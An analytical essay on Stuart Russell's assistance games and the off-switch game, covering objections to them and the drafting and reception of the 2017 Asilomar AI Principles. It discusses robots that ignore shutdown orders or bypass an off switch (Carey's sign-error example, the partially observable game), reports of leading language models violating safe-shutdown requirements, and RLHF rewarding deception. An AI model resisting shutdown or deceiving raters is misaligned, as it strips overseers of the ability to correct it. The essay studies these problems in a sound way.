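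### What had changed since Puerto Rico

Russell's 2015 slides sketched a cooperative form of IRL as one of several possible remedies. It was the only technical proposal that remained in the keynote, while the workshop slides had one line each on restricted systems and constraints.

Russell had also changed his explanation of why the robot would be cautious. In 2015 he wanted the machine to be averse to risk, so that it would explore carefully. The robot in the off-switch game has no such aversion. It maximises expected value, and it waits because it may be wrong and the human knows better.

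CIRL also partly resolves the tension in the 2015 slides between keeping a machine's goals fixed and letting people change them. The robot's goal of serving the human stays fixed, but its beliefs about what the human wants remain open to correction.

Russell had worked out most of this well before Asilomar. In *AI: The Story So Far*, slides for a colloquium series in mid-2016, he listed the same three ideas and argued informally that an uncertain robot would accept being switched off. By January 2017 he could call the off-switch result a theorem, and he had dropped the misleading Szilard quotation about grief.

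The problem that worried Russell in 2015, that an objective may omit some values, was still unsolved. The workshop slides end with a list of current topics, including what safety margins to use when the robot may be unaware of some dimensions of U, games with many humans and robots, and what an instruction is.

By 2019 Russell had replaced "values" with "preferences" in the three ideas. He also described the robot in the off-switch game as provably beneficial. Within the game this follows from the derivation, because waiting for a rational human is worth at least 0, the human's payoff if the robot is switched off. The proof covers a single decision by a human who knows U and doesn't make mistakes.

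### Objections and replies

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell also co-wrote, appeared four months after Asilomar and examined what happens when the human gives bad orders. It compared a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence about what the human wants. With a correct model of the human, the second robot does at least as well on average, and its advantage comes entirely from the orders it refuses. In simulations, it became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

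All of this depends on the robot's model being right. Suppose a robot assumes that people care only about saving time and energy, and its owner tells it to take the long way round so as not to wake the baby. The robot's model contains no reason for that order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and ignores it. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model omits something people care about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant factors. They recommended richer models and, for now, erring on the side of obedience.

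Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this wasn't enough. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In one case out of ten, the designers have made a sign error and the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human orders. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot is sure that carrying on is better.

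If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can benefit again, by 0.9 on average. But this protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations where the command works.

Carey objects that people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have got something wrong, and the theorem gives no assurance in those cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. He doesn't dispute the theorem itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct. Carey's objection seems right and is probably the most serious of the objections. Richer models reduce the risk, but only for errors that the designers thought to allow for.

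Another difficulty is inferring people's values from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Someone who burns the milk every morning may like burnt milk and burn it on purpose, or hate burnt milk and be bad at heating milk. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so even knowing exactly what a person does in every situation isn't enough to determine what they want.

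Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. If a sensible planner with some reward function explains the behaviour, a planner that picks the worst actions under the opposite reward function explains it equally well and is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a machine needs some assumptions about human rationality that it can't get from observation.

Russell had told the workshop that IRL shouldn't assume optimal behaviour, and later work relaxed that assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's best choice for any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human error. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a way to solve CIRL games with exponentially less computation, which also works when the humans aren't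 fully rational. A robot can use these methods to choose its actions once it has a description of how people go wrong, but someone still has to supply that description, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result stands. This may be less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds, since people largely agree about which of their acts are mistakes, and designers could build in some of that agreement.

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, again with Russell among the authors, dropped this assumption. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and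 running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average value of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The overall average is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So a perfectly cooperative assistant with a perfectly rational human will sometimes bypass the off switch.

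In this game, the human benefits when the assistant bypasses them, and the assistant doesn't need to do so if either side can tell the other everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues found cases where limited communication, or a better-informed human, makes the assistant defer less.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and questions whether there is a true utility function to learn. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, a robot that is uncertain about a person's utility function is still wrong to assume that the person has one. One possible response is to keep the game but change how it represents preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for machines that can handle incomplete preferences, where a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent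 between them.

### Assistance games since 2025

Researchers now usually call CIRL and related formulations assistance games. The dominant way to train AI assistants is instead reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's responses and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues point out in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that raters can be fooled, so RLHF can reward deception. Russell described a similar problem with reward signals at Asilomar.

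*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* reports that researchers have observed several leading language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violating the requirements for safe shutdown. This is evidence that the off-switch problem Russell described is real, but it doesn't test his solution, because developers didn't train these models through assistance games.

Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, trained an assistant that way. It helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals, and this one had more than 10^400. Standard reinforcement learning failed, mainly because an assistant that isn't given the goal makes many mistakes early on and learns to do almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict rewards and the human's next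 actions, and a separate search procedure to choose what to do.

In tests with a simulated human, the assistant cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. It also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When the assistant built a wall too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest of the extra blocks.

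This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. It is weaker evidence about safety, since the experiment had no off switch. The training and test houses also came from the same collection, so the assistant's expectations about what people want were roughly right from the start. The experiment therefore didn't test Carey's objection, which concerns cases where those expectations are wrong.

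Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how little it takes for a robot using plain IRL to become uncorrectable. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The human wants shape A, for which the next block must go on the side. For shape B, it could equally well go on the side or on top. If b is the robot's initial probability for A, then after seeing the human place a block on the side it raises this to

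b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below one third, the result is still below one half, so the robot builds B. Placing the block on top would only make the robot more confident in B, so the human can't stop it. The robot can avoid this mistake by assuming that the human chose the move to inform it. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, where the meaning is clear, so a block on the side indicates A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for a class of games in which one well-chosen move can reveal the goal. Solving assistance games exactly is still intractable in general.

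Researchers have come somewhat closer to proving Russell's "desired theorem." *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated assistance games between a human and an assistant. In the long run, the pair earns on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning method too, which real people may not do. 63% of the best joint result could also be less than a capable person would achieve alone, so the guarantee doesn't yet establish that people are better off with the machine.

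## The superintelligence panel and the drafting of the Asilomar AI Principles

On the afternoon of 7 January 2017, the day after his keynote, Russell joined a panel called "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" Tegmark moderated it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The other eight panellists were Bostrom, Hassabis, Musk, Selman, Tallinn, the philosopher David Chalmers, the writer Sam Harris, and Ray Kurzweil of Google, author of *The Singularity Is Near*. Conn's programme lists their topic as what would probably happen if people built human-level AI, and what they would like to happen. At the same conference, participants argued over a list of principles for the field, which FLI published later that month as the Asilomar AI Principles.

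### The panel

Tegmark started with quick questions that each panellist answered in turn. According to Metz (2018), in the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, one question was whether superintelligence is possible. Each panellist said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No" and got a knowing laugh.

The Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, a trade blog post that links to the video, places the joke at a different question, whether superintelligence will happen. By its account, all nine panelists thought superintelligence was possible, and all but Musk and Bostrom immediately answered yes when asked whether it would happen. Bostrom answered "probably", and Harris added that only a catastrophe could prevent it.

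If this is right, Russell gave two one-word answers. The second went further than his Puerto Rico slides, where he claimed only a non-negligible chance of superintelligence in the medium term. But he gave no date with that yes, so he hadn't necessarily changed his mind about how soon it might come.

The press reports don't quote Russell beyond this, though other panellists made points he had made before. Selman expected machines to pass human abilities in some areas well before others, much as Russell had in 2015. Big Think quotes Harris as saying that people who find it consoling that superintelligence may be 50 or 100 years away are assuming this is long enough to learn how to build it safely. Russell had made the same point with his imaginary email from aliens due in 30 to 50 years. The panellists' estimates of how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ranged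 from days to years.

Rufo Guerreschi, a blogger, made a rough transcript of some of the later discussion. In Guerreschi's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, Hassabis worried about a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety because safety work doesn't make their systems more capable. Bostrom thought it would be hard to slow AI down in general, but hoped that whoever got there first would have enough of a lead to pause for a few months. Kurzweil argued that even perfectly safe AI would be dangerous if controlled by a totalitarian government. Guerreschi concluded that the panel mostly agreed on the need for international governance. But he quotes only a few of the nine, and Russell isn't one of them, so his account is poor evidence of what Russell thought.

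### How FLI drafted the principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began with reports that other groups had published on the opportunities and threats of AI. It compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, looked for overlaps, and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that the institute surveyed attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups went through the new list. They improved some principles, added several, and in some cases produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all the attendees which versions they supported. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

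Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed because of this method. In an interview with FLI's Ariel Conn, he called the list "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the White House and the engineering association IEEE (Conn 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*). He thought the field already had several sets of principles and needed someone to consolidate them.

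Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, was less impressed. His *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes a lunch session where "a bunch of geniuses" debated the wording of "generic platitudes", such as that the benefits of AI should go to everybody. A Harvard philosophy professor led the discussion at Alexander's table, which reached an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. Friends at other tables reported reactions ranging from eye-rolling to intense emotional involvement, and his girlfriend said some tables did everything short of coming to blows.

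The 90% threshold helps explain why people who argued so hard ended up with platitudes. With 150 people voting, 16 objectors can block a principle. The easiest way to win them over is to remove whatever they object to, and specific claims attract more objections than general ones.

The threshold also applied to each principle separately, so it doesn't follow that 90% of participants agreed with the whole list. If every principle had exactly 90% support and the objections fell at random, the share of participants who supported all 23 would be

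0.9²³ ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. The real share was surely much higher, since the same people probably objected to several principles and some principles may have had almost no opponents. FLI's account doesn't give the vote on each one, so it's hard to tell how much higher.

Alexander thought the conference as a whole had convinced everyone that everyone else valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He considered this a success because researchers had been hiding their interest in the subject. One speaker described a postdoc who kept his work on AI safety secret from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too.

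### Russell's part in the drafting

Russell was one of the conference's organisers and signed the principles. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) includes him in a short list of signatories in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). But FLI's account of the drafting uses "we" throughout and doesn't name any drafters. FLI also interviewed fifteen people about the principles, including Dragan and Selman but not Russell, according to its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*.

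Russell's seat on the organising committee doesn't necessarily mean that he wrote the principles or got the wording he wanted. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher, sat on the same seven-member committee. When FLI asked her about the principle on value alignment, she said she would be "even more general than what you've written", and wanted it to cover systems that work closely with people as well as highly autonomous ones. She was evidently talking about text that someone else had written.

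CSER (2017) quotes its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as saying he was delighted that the centre's "researchers and advisers helped develop and agree" the principles. Russell was on CSER's advisory board in 2015, so Ó hÉigeartaigh may have meant him among others. But helping to develop the principles could mean only answering the surveys and joining a lunch table, which every participant could do.

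There is much better evidence that Russell helped draft the 2015 research priorities document. Its footnote names him as a drafter, and Tegmark (2017), in a passage of *Life 3.0* written on the flight home from Asilomar, credits him with helping to prepare it for discussion in Puerto Rico. FLI's account of the principles does not credit him in this way, so attributing any particular principle to him is guesswork. Comparing the principles with his earlier texts can show only that they agree with his views.

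### Principles 1 and 10

The first of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), titled "Research Goal", is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Russell had asked for something very similar in his Edge comment of November 2014, in which he wanted researchers to replace the field's existing aim with intelligence provably aligned with human values. His slides in Beijing in 2013 described that existing aim as creating intelligent systems, "the more intelligent, the better", and he used the line again in Puerto Rico.

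This is the closest match between the principles and Russell's own writing. But FLI was also using the word "beneficial" prominently by then, in the title of the 2015 open letter and the name of the 2017 conference, so anyone at FLI could have written the sentence.

Under Principle 10, Value Alignment, highly autonomous systems should be designed so that their "goals and behaviors can be assured to ...". The phrase "value alignment" was central to Russell's work, and "assured" is a softer version of his "provably". "Throughout their operation" fits his concern that machines might change their goals or resist correction.

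Principle 10, however, leaves out Russell's main idea, that the machine should be uncertain about what people want. A designer could follow the principle by writing down an objective, checking it carefully, and fixing it permanently in the machine, which is the approach Russell had criticised in his keynote. His own design would also satisfy the principle, if it worked. Principle 16, Human Control, is even closer to the approach he had criticised, since it describes people delegating decisions to AI "to accomplish human-chosen objectives".

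The idea was omitted even though some people at Asilomar had heard of it. Alexander came away from the conference thinking that "a whole bunch of problems go away" if a machine treats its reward as information about a goal it understands imperfectly. In keeping with the conference's confidentiality rules, he didn't say whose idea this was, but it matches what Russell presented. According to Alexander, the technical people there thought it was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up.

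A better explanation for the omission of Russell's idea is that it is a method, while the principles state aims. It would also have had trouble reaching 90% agreement because it needed so much new research. Including it would probably have been a mistake, since the off-switch result was only months old and Carey's objection to that result hadn't yet appeared.

Even Dragan, who had developed the idea with Russell, didn't use it when FLI asked her about Principle 10. Robots won't revolt, she said, but they will optimise whatever people tell them to, so people need to "tell them to optimize for the world we actually want". That sums up the problem well for a general audience, but taken literally, it means people specify the objective, which she and Russell were trying to avoid.

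### Objections to the principles

Lin supported the list but had doubts about many of its words. He told FLI that "beneficial" in Principle 1 isn't defined, and that a policy benefiting most people usually harms some. He thought the principle implicitly assumed consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. That view can permit severe harm to a few people if it makes many others happier, and it doesn't easily account for rights and duties.

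He had a similar objection to Russell's work. Even if a machine can align itself perfectly with any values, someone still has to decide which values are right, and some people's values are bad. This seems correct about what Russell had shown by 2017, since a robot that helped a malicious owner would be playing the CIRL game well. Russell knew about this problem but hadn't solved it.

Under Principle 21, planning for catastrophic risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin pointed out that very large harms can dominate such a calculation even when they are extremely unlikely. He gave the example of a catastrophe that would affect everyone, with a probability of 0.000001%. If it would kill 7.5 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

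0.00000001 × 7,500,000,000 = 75

which would justify a modest effort to prevent it. If the calculation also includes a trillion people who would otherwise be born in future, the expected loss rises to about 10,000 lives, although the catastrophe is no more likely than before. The principle gives no guidance on which number to use. This matters less for Russell's argument, because he never relied on tiny probabilities.

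Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also signed with reservations. His concern was Principle 19, Capability Caution, under which people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". He agreed with it because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind, but he felt it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he thought distracted from more urgent dangers. He worried much more about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people, than about a system deciding to do so by itself.

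Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended the same principle to FLI. He argued that cryptographers assume the worst case by default, and that people working on AI safety should likewise assume AI will become as capable as possible, because they will have lost little if they are wrong.

Weld reads too much into Principle 19, which concerns how capable AI might become, not when. The principle is close to the lesson Russell drew from Rutherford and Szilard, that an expert's "never" is a bad basis for planning. But Weld has a point about priorities. Yampolskiy's argument works only if preparing for the worst case takes little effort away from other work, and it does take some away if the same researchers could be working on nearer problems.

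Principles 7 and 8 call for transparency when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin called this "much too narrow" in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017). He argued that many of an advanced system's actions will be too complex and subtle for people to notice. Since Principles 19 and 20 acknowledge how much AI might change human life, he thought the public should know what purposes such systems serve and how they pursue them.

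Hibbard's proposal would help with a weakness in Russell's approach. A robot with a sign error in its objective, like the one in Carey's example, might behave normally until the error mattered, but someone who could inspect the objective might find the error in advance. However, this requires more than openness from companies. Slate Star Codex reports that several speakers at Asilomar worried that nobody could read a system's reasons from its connection weights, even with full access to them.

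### The race between developers

Russell had warned of an industrial and military race since 2013. The principle titled "AI Arms Race" covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Under Principle 5, which covers the race between developers, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hassabis used almost the same words on the panel. He may have been drawing on the draft list, or he and the drafters may have been using a common phrase.

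Alexander reported the reasoning behind this worry. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip safety testing. Suppose that finishing first is worth 100, and that an untested system has a 20% chance of failing disastrously, in which case nobody gains anything. If both teams test or both skip, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one team skips, it always wins. The average payoff to a team is then:

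| | Other team tests | Other team skips |
|---|---|---|
| Team tests | 50 | 0 |
| Team skips | 80 | 40 |

Each team does better by skipping, whatever the other does. But if both skip, they get 40 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both tested. Both would gain from an agreement to test, but each would be tempted to break it.

Principle 5 calls for cooperation but includes no way to sustain it. Alexander concluded that a race within a country requires regulation, and a race between countries requires international cooperation. The conference was badly placed to arrange international cooperation because most attendees were American or European and had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Bostrom's hope for a large lead also makes sense in this example, since a team far enough ahead to test and still finish first gets 100 by testing and only 80 by skipping. But nobody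 can create such a lead by signing a principle.

Lin doubted that the field could cooperate even informally. He said that doctors, lawyers and architects have licences, required training and professional codes, while anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer. He described the AI community as a "Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities".

### California's resolutions and the 2025 statement

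On 30 August 2018, California's legislature completed its adoption of ACR 215, a resolution by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley in support of the 23 principles. No member of either house voted against it. FLI called the adoption historic, but acknowledged that the principles don't establish enforceable policy.

Five years later, Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced an almost identical resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023). It passed its committee by 10 votes to 0 in July and the Assembly by 74 to 0 on 14 August. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee nine days later, but it went no further, and the legislative record lists it as failed. No organisation had registered support or opposition.

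The Assembly committee's analysis of ACR 96 shows how loosely people could read the principles. According to the analysis, they are meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits. The analysis also claims that the measure doesn't specifically address the threat of human extinction, which AI company leaders had warned about that May, but Principle 21 covers "catastrophic or existential risks".

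By June 2023, 5,720 people had signed the principles, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers. FLI's page still showed the same total more than two years later, so either nobody else had signed or FLI had stopped updating the count. By then the page also linked to FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which had more than 106,000 signatures.

The 2025 statement is much stricter than the principles. Under Principle 23, developers may build superintelligence if it is for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Requiring consensus on safety before development is closer to Russell's "provably beneficial AI" than anything in Principle 23, although scientists can agree that a system is safe without having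 proved it.
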